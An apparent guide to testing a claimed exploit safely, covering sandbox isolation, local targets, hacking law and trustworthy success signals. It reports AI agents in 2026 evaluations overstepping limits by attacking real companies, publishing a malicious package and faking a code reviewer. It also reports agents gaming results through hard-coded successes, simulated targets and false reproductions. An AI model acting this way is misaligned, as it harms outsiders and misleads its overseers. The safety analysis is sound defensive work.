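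The developer chooses most of these settings, and the model may be unable to change them. It can still check them and tell the user what they are. If it can't determine whether outbound network access is blocked, it should treat the sandbox as connected.

### Agents on the user's own computer

Testing an exploit is much riskier for a coding agent on the user's computer, because a script it runs can already reach the user's files, passwords and local network. A process sandbox around the agent's commands helps, but it shares the computer's kernel, and the user may have given the agent broad access for its normal work. For a suspicious exploit, the agent should start a virtual machine with no shared folders and no network, or move the test to a hosted sandbox. If it can do neither, it shouldn't run the code.

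Anthropic's Claude Code runs on the user's computer, but it also has a web version. InfoQ (2025) reported that the web version copies the user's repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages and sets internet access according to the user's choice. The sandbox holds only a limited credential for git, the tool that tracks changes to code. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each git request, for instance to confirm that it changes only the permitted branch, and then adds the real credential. The user's computer is much safer this way, though anything that runs in the virtual machine can still reach the copied repository.

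Some assistants have both a hosted code execution tool and a command tool that runs on the user's machine. Anthropic warns that Claude can confuse the two, using the wrong tool or assuming that a file in one environment exists in the other. Developers can give an assistant both tools by accident, because adding Anthropic's current web search tool can also switch on hosted code execution. The confusion normally causes a failed command, but in an exploit test it could lead the assistant to run the hostile script on the user's machine. A simple check is to list the files before running the script. If the user's own documents appear, the assistant is in the wrong environment.

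### Claims that attack the sandbox

Sandbox products have vulnerabilities too. Agache and colleagues cite two from 2018 in a Linux interface that containers can use to learn about the system. The gVisor developers cite POPSS, a processor-related flaw that affected Xen, a program for running virtual machines. To exploit it, an attacker only had to be able to run code on the machine and didn't need a particular system call or file. Processor flaws can also let one virtual machine read another's data when both run on the same chip. A tester can reduce these risks by keeping the host up to date, but can't remove them.

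Most claimed exploits target something other than the sandbox, so testing them is unlikely to cause an escape. But if the user claims a flaw in a kernel, a container system or a virtual machine monitor, and the sandbox depends on that same component, a successful test will break the sandbox. The tested component therefore has to run inside another boundary that doesn't depend on it.

A script meant to give an ordinary Linux user full control through a kernel bug would attack the host's kernel if run in a container. In a virtual machine it attacks only the guest's kernel, so the exploit can succeed while the host stays safe. The script then controls everything in the guest, including any key left there.

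A hosted code tool is a poor place to test an exploit, even if the code can't escape, because the assistant often can't choose the kernel. *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (Willison, November 2024) quotes OpenAI's rules for security researchers who thought they had broken out of Code Interpreter. According to those rules, researchers who saw a kernel version from 2016 were still inside. Running an exploit for a recent Linux kernel on that older one would have shown nothing useful.

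Safely testing a claimed container escape requires a container inside a virtual machine. If the exploit works, the script reaches the virtual machine but still has to escape it to reach the host. The tester can handle a claimed gVisor escape the same way, and gVisor's default mode runs well inside a virtual machine.

Virtual machine escapes are harder to contain. A tester can run the vulnerable monitor inside a second virtual machine, but Bogomolov noted in 2023 that some processors and cloud services didn't support this. The two layers may also share the flaw. Firecracker and many QEMU installations both rely on the virtualization code in the Linux kernel, so swapping one monitor for the other doesn't help if the bug is in that code. It is safer to use a separate physical computer with no network connection and nothing of value on it, and to erase it afterwards. This is also the safer way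 to test a claimed processor flaw, because every sandbox on a machine uses its processor.

Few assistants have a spare physical computer. An assistant without one should not run such an exploit and should tell the user that the claim remains untested. It can still check any parts of the claim that it can verify by reading alone.

An assistant should never test a claimed escape from its provider's sandbox by trying it there, because that sandbox is a live system that may sit beside other customers' work. In its rules, OpenAI treats running code inside Code Interpreter as normal use and asks anyone who claims to have escaped for evidence from outside the sandbox. A user with such a claim should take it to the provider's reporting program.

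### Minimum isolation for each kind of claim

For ordinary software, the minimum isolation depends more on the supplied code than on the claimed flaw, since a script presented as a libcurl test can attack the kernel. A plain container is therefore not enough on a machine anyone cares about, but a container inside a throwaway virtual machine is. Every row of the table in which the code runs also requires no outbound network access, no real credentials, resource limits and a fresh environment.

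| Kind of claim | Minimum isolation |
|---|---|
| Flaw in a library or ordinary program, such as libcurl | gVisor or a small virtual machine |
| Flaw in a web application | The same, with the application, its database and the script on one internal network |
| Break of an encryption scheme that needs only calculation | gVisor or a small virtual machine, with a longer time limit |
| Program that uses up memory or disk when attacked | Virtual machine with firm limits set by the host |
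| Flaw in Windows or in a device driver | Full virtual machine that supports the system or device, since Firecracker supports neither Windows nor most devices |
| Linux kernel flaw that gives a local user full control | Virtual machine running the named kernel version |
| Linux kernel flaw that an attacker can trigger over a network | Two virtual machines on a private network with no route out |
| Escape from a container or from gVisor | The container or gVisor inside a disposable virtual machine |
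| Escape from a virtual machine | Separate, disconnected physical computer that the tester erases afterwards; otherwise don't run it |
| Processor flaw | Separate, disconnected physical computer with the affected processor; otherwise don't run it |
| Escape from the assistant's own hosted sandbox | Don't run it; refer the user to the provider's reporting program |

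## Using a local target instead of a live system

The libcurl script also needs a target. By default, the assistant should run it only against a local target, a copy or small model of the attacked system that the tester owns and builds inside the sandbox.

A live test can crash a stranger's server, destroy data or expose private information. For example, proving that a live web shop shows one customer another's invoices requires opening a real customer's invoice. The test may also be a crime. The owner's permission would remove the legal problem, but the assistant can rarely confirm it. A user who says "it's my server" may own the website but rent the machine from a hosting company that has its own rules and other customers.

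A live system also makes a poor test. The tester can't attach a memory checker to it, restore it to a clean state or be sure which version it runs. If the attack fails, the exploit may still work, because a firewall may have blocked it. A local target usually takes some time to set up but gives better evidence.

### The exact version of the software

For open-source software, the best target is a local copy of the software itself. In the libcurl case, the assistant downloads the source code of the named release from the curl project, checks the project's signature on it and compiles it with a memory checker. It then writes a short program that uses libcurl to fetch one page from the user's fake server, as an ordinary application would. The server should listen only on the loopback address, which accepts connections only from the same computer.

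The version number alone may not show whether a package is vulnerable, because Debian and other Linux distributors often add security fixes to an old release without moving to a newer one. A libcurl package from Debian can therefore carry the number of a vulnerable release but already contain the fix. If the assistant tests that package and sees no bad write, the result applies to Debian's package and may not hold for the curl project's release. Build options matter too, because libcurl can be compiled without support for certain protocols, and a flaw in code that was left out can't appear. The user can run `curl --version` and paste in the output, which lists the version, supporting libraries and protocols.

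If libcurl writes past the end of its memory in this setup, the release has the flaw, at least with these options. The result doesn't show whether any particular website or device is vulnerable, but the maintainers can fix the flaw without knowing that.

A web application takes more work because it needs a database and accounts. To test the claim about invoices, the assistant can install the shop's software, invent two customers with one invoice each, log in as the first and try to open the second customer's invoice. A fresh installation may lack the plug-in or setting that causes the problem on the real shop. If the user runs that shop, they can share its settings without sharing any customer data.

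Some closed-source products can also run locally. A desktop program may have a trial version, and an emulator can sometimes run a home router's software. The license may restrict testing, so the user should read it first.

### Training applications

Developers have also written deliberately vulnerable applications, such as Damn Vulnerable Web Application and Juice Shop. Juice Shop, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, is an imitation online store full of known flaws. These applications suit users who are learning or who want to check whether a tool works at all.

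Suppose a user has a script that supposedly detects SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor's text reach a website's database as a command, and wants to try it on a restaurant's website. The assistant can instead test the script on a local copy of Juice Shop, a web application deliberately built with flaws of this kind. If the script finds none of them, it probably doesn't work. If it finds them, the user learns that it can detect SQL injection, but not whether the restaurant's website is vulnerable.

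### A copy of a blockchain

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, and it often controls money. A user might claim that anyone can withdraw other people's deposits from one. Testing this on the real blockchain could steal the deposits, and the transaction may be irreversible. Other people can often see a transaction before the network processes it, and some run software that copies profitable ones, so even a well-meant test could reveal the attack to them.

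The contract's compiled code and balances are public, so tools such as Anvil and Hardhat can create a local copy of the blockchain as it stood after a chosen block (a numbered batch of transactions). The assistant can run the user's script against the copy and compare the balances before and after. It should record the block number so that others can repeat the test.

These tools normally fetch each piece of data from a real blockchain server when a program first requests it, which they can't do with egress turned off. The assistant can run the copying tool in a separate environment that can reach one blockchain server, and let the script reach only the copying tool. It should also remove any real server address or private key from the script, because a script with both can send a real transaction.

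These tools can produce a false success because they let a tester give any account any balance, or act as any account without its key. If the script starts by acting as the contract's owner, the withdrawal doesn't show that a stranger could do the same. Even a fair success shows only that the exploit works on the network's state at the time it was copied. A contract that relies on outside price data, or on how other traders react, may behave differently on the real network.

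### A minimal model of the flaw

If the assistant can't obtain or run the software but knows what flaw the user suspects, it can write a small program that contains only that flaw.

Suppose the user believes that a closed-source program adds 8 to a length supplied by the server and stores the sum as a 32-bit number. The largest such number is 4,294,967,295, and a larger sum wraps around to start again from zero. If the server supplies 4,294,967,290, the program would store the sum as 2, set aside two bytes of memory and then copy far more into them. A ten-line script that models the calculation can confirm this arithmetic in a second.

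A local model of the suspected flaw tests only the user's reasoning. The real program may reject large lengths before adding them, or store the sum in a 64-bit number, which has room for it. The model is built on the user's assumptions, so it will reproduce any mistakes in them along with the suspected flaw. If the arithmetic is harmless, the user's explanation is wrong, but the program may still crash for another reason. The assistant should therefore report whether the reasoning holds or fails, and say that the software itself remains untested.

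### Services that nobody can copy

Many claims concern services that run only on their owner's computers. For example, a user with an account at an online invoicing service might claim that changing a number in a request brings up another company's invoice. No one but the service's owner can install a copy of it.

The assistant can start with the documentation, since the user may have found a link that the service designed to open an invoice for anyone who has it. The assistant can also examine the user's saved request and response, with personal details removed. The response may contain an error message or a sample invoice. But the documentation only describes what the service should do, and the assistant can't see the server code that checks permissions.

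The assistant can also build a small local server that deliberately gives out other people's invoices, and a second version that refuses to. The user's script should report a leak from the first and none from the second. If it reports a leak from both, it may be counting any reply as proof. This test can show that the script is faulty, but not that the real service is safe.

Some services offer a test mode with fake data. This is safer for customers, but it still runs on the service owner's computers, so the user needs the owner's permission to attack it.

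The remaining option is to send the claim to the owner. Many companies publish a security contact in a file called `security.txt` at a standard place on their website, or run a program for receiving reports. The owner can read the server's code, check its logs and repeat the request with test accounts. The user should send the evidence they already have and not collect more invoices. Until the owner replies, the assistant should call the claim untested.

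A harmless request to the live service can't settle whether the exploit works, because any request that settles it does what the owner forbids. Asking for the user's own invoice is harmless but doesn't show whether the user can get anyone else's. Asking for a stranger's invoice would test that, but if the exploit works, the server's answer reveals the invoice. Asking only for the software's version is milder, but as with Debian's packages, the version number may not show whether the fix is installed.

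A tester also cannot always predict what a request will do. In a 2026 security exercise, a Claude model had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. According to Anthropic, the model reached a real company's application and deleted a user's account there.

The objection to using a local target is stronger when the user owns two accounts on the live service and wants to see whether one can read the other's invoice, because a leak would reveal only the user's own data. Many companies that invite security testing ask testers to use their own accounts in this way. If this company's published rules allow the test, the user can make the request by hand and bring the reply back to the assistant. If they don't, owning both accounts doesn't give the user permission to get around the service's access controls.

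### What the law allows

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, bans obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, among other things. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). According to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022), the Court held that people who are allowed to access data don't break this ban by accessing it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling doesn't help a tester who breaks into data they had no right to access.

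In May 2022 the Department of Justice (2022) told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. Legal News (2022) reported that looking for flaws to extort a device's owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act.

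The Justice Department's policy offers limited protection because it describes how the department will use its own discretion and doesn't change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act itself. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the policy as a formal version of what the department had long done informally. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* stresses that the policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher under the Act. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, adds that state hacking laws remain a threat and that some are broader than the federal one.

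The Department of Justice has archived its press release announcing the policy, with a notice that the information may be outdated. Archiving the release doesn't cancel the policy, but anyone relying on the policy should check the department's current instructions to prosecutors.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter on paper. A person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with the intent to gain access that they know is unauthorized, so a single request can be enough. The Act as passed has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one for researchers who meet certain safeguards. A tester in the UK should get the owner's permission unless they have confirmed that such a defence has become law.

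Bug bounty programs are the most common way to get that permission. Each program's scope lists the systems people may test and usually the methods they may use. Many programs forbid overloading a server, deceiving employees or reading more data than the proof requires. Permission for one system doesn't extend to others. For example, when the curl project paid for reports, it couldn't authorize anyone to attack the websites and devices that use libcurl, because the project doesn't own them.

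It is less clear who is responsible when an AI agent sends the request. After agents attacked real organizations during tests in 2026, Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, said in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint. That overstates prosecutors' duty in the United States, where they can decline cases, but an AI company can't count on them to do so.

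### When a local test reaches real systems

In those 2026 tests, professional evaluators used capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well AI models could hack. In these exercises, a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The developers' usual safeguards against misuse were off because the evaluators wanted to see what the models could do without them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The exercises came from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

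In one exercise, Irregular invented a company whose name matched a real website's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one because the site was little known. The instructions gave the internal addresses of the practice target, but in four runs Claude had trouble with that target, found the real company online and attacked it, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data.

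In another exercise, the setup instructions for employees included installing a Python package that didn't exist. Claude published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python users install software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Claude had never targeted, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to go further. In a third exercise, a model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one.

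In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it then broke into a stranger's machine.

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target in an Irregular exercise. Meta also made a disclosure, and ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* notes that Irregular ran the environments in all three companies' cases. Irregular traces the disclosures to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic says that its first three incidents involved three different ones. Either way, the three companies' cases are not independent failures, because the open network was a fault at one evaluator.

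In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in late July. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, mostly in one long effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

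In the most serious attempt, described in AISI's technical report (excerpted in Willison, 2026), an agent searched GitHub for words from its task and found a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed malicious code to the project and invented a second reviewer to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it in a sandbox, and the agent briefly gained access to that sandbox, which suggests that the sandbox allowed outbound connections. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. No agent broke out of AISI's own virtual machines, but the agents didn't need to because they already had internet access.

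These events were rare at Irregular and much more common at AISI. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that search missed some transcripts. AISI's rate was about one in 12, in tests that gave agents open internet access and a hard task that was sometimes set up incorrectly. Another evaluator, METR (2026), said a first scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

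These figures are not estimates of how often an ordinary assistant would do this, because the models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the first three incidents. But the faults in the setup were mundane, and someone testing a user's exploit could easily repeat them.

The models often strayed after their intended target failed or seemed impossible to break. If a user's claim is false, the exploit will never work on the local target, and an assistant told to make it work may likewise start looking for other targets.

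### Checks before the run

Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before every run, since people keep registering new websites. A recheck would have caught the matching company name but not the Python package, because nobody had registered that package's name. *Your evaluation's fake names should be unclaimable* argues that testers should use names nobody else can register. Internet standards reserve domain endings such as `.test`, `.example` and `.invalid` for this purpose, and certain blocks of numeric addresses. Public package collections have no reserved names, so the tester has to register a placeholder there or, more simply, run a private collection inside the sandbox.

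A reserved name may reveal to a model that it is in a test, which is a drawback for someone studying how the model behaves. This doesn't matter when an assistant is checking a user's exploit, because the assistant already knows it is running a test. Even when it uses reserved names, the assistant still has to find and replace any real address in the user's script.

The next check is that the network is closed. Irregular's environment was supposed to be isolated, and Anthropic's instructions said it was, but the internet was open and neither company knew. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation. Before adding the user's script to the sandbox, the tester can try to contact an outside machine they own from there, by name and by numeric address. No traffic should reach that machine, and the host's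 records should show that it blocked each attempt.

The assistant also needs its scope written as an instruction. Anthropic advises "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second can turn out to be false. Its September analysis gives some evidence for this. Researchers reran Claude Opus 4.7's attack on the company with the matching name from points partway through, changing what the model saw. With no change, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of reruns. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero.

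Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name, but when researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time. The reruns cover one model in one situation, so the result may not generalize, but they suggest that an assistant won't reliably stop just because the target looks real.

A list of targets isn't enough if the network has to stay open. AISI's instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems they could not, but OpenAI noted that they didn't explain how agents could use the internet. For the libcurl test, the written scope could be:

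> Attack only the test program on this sandbox's loopback address. Do not contact any other machine. If the program stops responding or the exploit fails, stop and report what happened.

The last sentence lets the assistant end the job without succeeding. When researchers gave the internal research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of finding that its target was down.

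Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each exercise has a solution. Someone testing a user's claim can't do that, because the test is meant to find out whether the exploit can work. They can still confirm the target is running by having the libcurl program fetch an ordinary page before it receives the user's odd reply.

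## Designing a run that can show the claim false

The test program now runs in the sandbox and fetches an ordinary page with libcurl, so the assistant can send it the user's odd reply. Before doing so, the assistant has to choose a success signal, which is the observable event that the test treats as proof that the exploit worked. A badly chosen signal can appear even when the claim is false.

The supplied script's own output is the easiest signal to use, but also the worst. Suppose the script prints "overflow confirmed" after it sends the reply. The script is only the server and has no access to the memory of the program that connected to it, so it would print the same line if libcurl had rejected the reply. The user may have seen that line many times and sincerely believe it.

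A signal that the exploit worked is trustworthy if something other than the supplied code checks for it, it can't occur without the forbidden effect, and it disappears in a control run. A control run is the same test on a target where the exploit should fail, such as the patched version of the software.

In the libcurl case, the signal is the memory checker's report of a bad write, read from a log the script can't alter. A control run is harder to arrange because the user says the flaw is unknown, so nobody has patched it.

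As a control, the assistant can have the same server send an ordinary reply of the same size. If the checker still reports a bad write, the odd reply isn't the cause. The assistant can also add the missing length check to a copy of libcurl, at the place the user blames, and repeat the test. If the bad write disappears, the flaw is probably where the user says it is. Writing this fix doesn't strengthen the attack, and the maintainers will need one.

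The control should differ from the original target in only one respect. If the assistant uses an older libcurl release with different build options, the exploit may fail there because of the options.

Even a clean control run can't show that a crash is more than an ordinary bug, because developers patch those too.

### Four common signals

To test a claim that an attacker can run commands, testers often have the exploit create an empty marker file with an agreed name. The file is harmless, but its existence doesn't show which program created it. If the exploit script and the target run under the same user account, the script can create the file itself. The assistant can run them under separate accounts, allow only the target's account to write to the marker file's folder, and check beforehand that the file isn't there. It should also choose a file the target would never create in normal use.

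To test a claim that an attacker can read private data, the assistant can place a long random string where only a successful exploit should reveal it. Nobody can guess such a string, so recovering it looks like conclusive evidence that the exploit works. Capture-the-flag exercises rely on the same signal, with the secret string as the flag.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI agents obtained flags in 240 exercises. Six recent models made 1,435 attempts and recovered 1,056 flags. They got 72.9% of the flags by carrying out an attack and 10.9% through reasoning that human reviewers could verify. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Language models did most of this sorting. Security researchers who rejudged 92 cases agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had taken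 place, so the shares are approximate.

In 151 of the unsupported cases, the agent could read the flag without an attack. Only 17 involved recalling the flag from training or looking it up. In one of these, a DeepSeek model couldn't download the program it was meant to examine, but called the exercise "well-known" and gave the correct flag. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target and found the answer in the organizers' published solution.

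A fresh secret for each run prevents recall and lookup, but not the much more common problem of a secret left in plain view. The assistant should keep the secret out of logs, setup files and anything else the script can read. Ideally, a small program outside the sandbox generates the secret and compares it with the output, so that the model running the test never sees it. Milner and colleagues also tried to detect unsupported flags from the command that produced them. Their detector marked 28.2% of the genuine cases and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as unsupported, so it could not tell the two apart, and a tester has to follow the whole sequence of events instead.

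A memory-error report is harder to obtain by accident, but it may describe a different error from the one the user claimed. The report lists the chain of function calls that led to the error. If the assistant's test program copies the downloaded page into a block of memory that is too small, the checker will correctly report a bad write, but the mistake is in the test program. A report that libcurl read past the end of a block, or never released some memory, also describes a different error.

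The last of the common signals is an execution trace, a record of which parts of a program ran. It can show that the odd reply reached the function the user blames. But ordinary replies may pass through that function too, so the trace alone doesn't show that anything went wrong there.

Other claims need different signals. In *ReproBench*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) listed the evidence they would accept for each type of flaw when judging attacks on routers, cameras and similar devices. The table gives part of that list, with a control for each flaw that could expose a false success.

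| Claimed flaw | Evidence He and colleagues accept | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Writing past the end of memory | Crash or memory-checker report | Ordinary input of the same size |
| Running the attacker's commands | Command output, a new file or an outgoing request | The same request without the command |
| Reading a forbidden file | Contents of a file on the device | A fresh random string in the file |
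| Getting past a login | A request that succeeds without logging in, compared with a logged-in one | A page that should refuse visitors, requested normally |
| SQL injection | Error message, leaked data or a telling change in the response | Similar input that contains no database command |
| Making a service unavailable | Crash or no response after the request | The same number of ordinary requests |

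### PoC-Gym

*POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an apparent success is false. PoC-Gym is a pipeline in which AI agents write exploits for known flaws in Java programs. The study used 20 CVEs and three pairs of agent and model: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, and Codex with the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

For each flaw, a model first wrote a goal, such as making the vulnerable program create a certain file, and a check, such as whether that file exists. The agent then wrote an exploit as a single Java program, and PoC-Gym ran it against the vulnerable software. If the exploit failed, PoC-Gym returned the reason to the agent and let it try again, for up to 10 rounds.

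PoC-Gym counted a run as an apparent success if the exploit finished without an error and printed an agreed marker. It instructed the agent to print the marker only after checking for the exploit's effect, but the agent wrote that check itself. In most runs, PoC-Gym also gave the agent a path through the software's code, from the attacker's input to a dangerous operation, and required the exploit to reach the end of that path. An automatic analysis had proposed these paths, and some were wrong.

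Of 338 runs, 116 appeared to succeed. The researchers reran those exploits and checked whether the code that ran included the flaw, which the benchmark's creators had located using the patch. Only 65 exploits reached the flaw, covering 12 of the 20 CVEs. The other 51, or 44%, printed the success marker without reaching it.

False successes were most common when the agent had no path to follow. Without one, 52 of 60 runs looked successful, but only 22 of those reached the flaw. With a path, 64 of 278 runs looked successful and 43 of those reached it. The stricter test used with a path passed a much smaller share of runs, and a smaller share of its successes were false (33%, compared with 58%). But the path also gave the agents extra information, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the stricter test.

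Gezgin and colleagues then read through the false successes. Some went wrong early, because the written goal was too general or the proposed path led to unrelated code. The others fell into five groups:

- **Hard-coded result.** The exploit produces the expected effect itself. For a flaw in Apache Dubbo, a framework for connecting services, the agent wrote its own component to run the command and never used Dubbo's.
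- **Simulated target.** The agent writes its own vulnerable code and attacks that. For a flaw in a library that unpacks archives, it wrote a new unpacking routine with the same weakness.
- **Bad check.** The exploit reports success whatever happens. One looked for a marker file, then printed a second success message even if the file was missing.
- **Legitimate use presented as an attack.** The exploit asks the software to do something it normally does. One called a file-creation function with ordinary settings and offered the new file as proof.
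- **Brute-force trying.** The exploit calls many functions with different inputs and hopes that one triggers the flaw. One searched a library for function names containing words such as "unpack" and "extract" and called them in turn.

A control run on the patched software would probably have exposed most of these. An exploit that creates its own marker file, attacks its own code or always prints success will still appear to succeed there. One that only uses the software as intended will normally keep working too. The benchmark includes a patched version of every program, but PoC-Gym's definition of a valid exploit doesn't require a run on it.

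An exploit can reach the vulnerable code and still fail, so even the 65 may include failures. In the study's example from JeecgBoot, a tool for building web applications, the proposed path ended at a line that logs an attempted SQL injection. An exploit that reaches this line has probably been caught by the program's filter. In another example, which the study labels successful, the exploit built a database query as text, checked that the text contained the attack string and printed the marker, all of which it could do without a database.

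The study is small, covers one programming language and uses models from 2025. Newer models probably write more working exploits, but they may not produce fewer false successes. Some secondary sources quote a different figure for PoC-Gym, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.

### Comparing before and after

*SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard for confirming flaws in smart contracts. A language model turns a written bug report into a test, and the system records a relevant value, such as who controls the contract, before and after the attack. The system counts a success only if the value changes as the report predicts. Models sometimes wrote a vulnerable version of the contract's function into the test and attacked that instead, so the system also removes such replacements.

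Two security experts judged the results. The system confirmed 119 of 139 bugs from a public collection, and 117 of those confirmations were correct (98.3%). It confirmed 370 of 428 bugs from professional audits, and 365 of those confirmations were correct (98.7%). We can learn little from these figures about a user's claim, because nearly all the reports in both sets were true. Even when a test only had to run without errors to count as confirmation, 87.6% and 93.4% of confirmations were correct.

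The patched contracts provide better evidence. Experts fixed all 139 bugs in the public collection and 100 of the audit bugs but left the reports unchanged, so every report was now false. Of the tests for these reports, 64 of the 139 and 57 of the 100 still ran without errors. The before-and-after comparison of values rejected all but one of those in each set, which cut the share of false reports that passed from roughly half to about 1%.

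False claims seem harder to reject in ordinary use than in tests on patched contracts. When Chen and colleagues used the system on findings from six automatic scanners, the experts agreed with 75% to 80% of the confirmations they checked. On a set of recent contracts, the system confirmed 236 of 545 findings. If the experts' samples are representative, it confirmed about one in six of the false findings, compared with 1% on patched contracts.

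Vague reports caused some of the wrong confirmations. For the scanner with the shortest descriptions, the model misread the description in 14 of 20 wrong confirmations and so tested for something else. A language model also makes the final decision on whether a change supports the report, so the signal isn't fully independent of the model.

### When a failed run proves nothing

If the libcurl test ends with no crash and no report from the memory checker, the claim may be false, or the test may lack a condition needed to trigger the flaw. In the second case, rejecting the claim would be a mistake.

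People testing published exploits often fail to reproduce real ones at first. Dang and colleagues had eight people try to reproduce 150 known vulnerabilities from public reports, and only 42 (28%) could be reproduced directly. The main obstacles were setting up the environment and missing information. Combining several reports on the same flaw, and using a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors, raised the total to 118 (78.7%). A tester who gave up after the first failure would have wrongly rejected at least 76 real vulnerabilities.

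Web applications, which take more work to set up, are especially difficult. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) tested three agents, each with three models, on 80 CVEs. The researchers had built a working environment and exploit for each flaw, so they knew all 80 were real. The agents' exploit code ran without errors in 25% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent and model, but triggered the flaw in only 8.8% to 21.3%.

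A missing detail can change a test's result. In a separate experiment on 12 SQL injection flaws, the best pair triggered 67% when the researchers supplied a valid login token, which lets a program act as a logged-in user. It triggered 50% of the same flaws when it had to log in by itself and 8% when it had no login information. An assistant without login details could have tested all 12 and wrongly reported that 11 weren't there.

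When the pair that did best across the whole benchmark also had to build the environment, it reproduced 63% of flaws in one class that mostly affects JavaScript libraries but none of the SQL injection flaws. A library such as libcurl needs little setup, so a failed test of it is usually stronger evidence than a failed test of a web shop. The models in this study date from 2025, and current ones may need less help.

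But newer models sometimes avoid a difficult setup. In a study by He and colleagues, agents were given only a CVE number and asked to obtain the affected device's software, start it and reproduce the flaw. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each tried 30 flaws three times, for 450 runs. In 204 runs (45.3%), the agent wrote a simulation of the device and attacked that instead. Only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw produced a convincing attack on the real software.

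The agent often hadn't checked whether it could get the real software. In 14 of 15 runs on one Xiaomi flaw, it assumed the software was unavailable. In the other run, it tried the company's download server and found the software there. He et al. attribute other failures to downloading the wrong version, unpacking it incorrectly or being unable to start it outside the device. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper reports 15 infrastructure failures in one place and 81 in another.

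A simulation of this kind resembles the minimal model from the previous section, and the assistant can use one if it tells the user that it is a simulation. The agents' mistake was to present theirs as a reproduction of the real flaw.

After a failed run, the assistant should find out how far the test got. An execution trace is more useful here than it is as a success signal. In the libcurl case, it might show that:

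- The program never received the reply. The claim remains untested.
- libcurl received the reply but never called the function the user blames, perhaps because this build lacks the necessary protocol. The assistant needs a different build.
- The function ran, checked the length and rejected the reply. This is good evidence against the user's explanation.

The assistant should also confirm that it would have noticed a real bad write, by adding a deliberate one to the test program and seeing whether the memory checker reports it. If it doesn't, the checker isn't working and the earlier run proves nothing. Even a working checker can miss a write that lands far enough away to be in another valid block of memory.

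For a claim that depends on timing, one run is rarely enough. If a real flaw shows up in one run out of 20, a tester who tries 20 times will still miss it about 36% of the time. Sixty tries reduce that to about 5%, if each run starts fresh.

The assistant can correct the target's version, settings and supporting services without improving the attack. Repairing the exploit is a separate decision. The corrections should match how people use the software. If the exploit works only after the assistant turns off a protection that is on by default, the result supports the claim only for systems without that protection.

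### How much a result changes the odds

Doubtful signals and poor environments affect the probability that a claim is true, and a calculation shows by how much. The rates here are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that 5% of claims are true, that the test detects 90% of real exploits, and that 40% of false claims also produce the success signal. The probability that a claim is true after an apparent success is then:

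(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 10.6%

If 50 of 1,000 claims are true, the test detects 45 of them, but 380 of the 950 false claims also appear to succeed. Only 45 of the 425 apparent successes, or about 11%, are real. An apparent success therefore raises the probability that a claim is true from 5% to about 11%, but the claim is still very likely false.

Now suppose the assistant adds a control run and counts a claim as failed if the signal appears in both runs, which cuts the false successes from 40% to 2%. Only 19 false claims still pass. Of the 64 apparent successes, 45 are real, or about 70%.

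The table adds a poor environment, in which the test detects only half of the real exploits.

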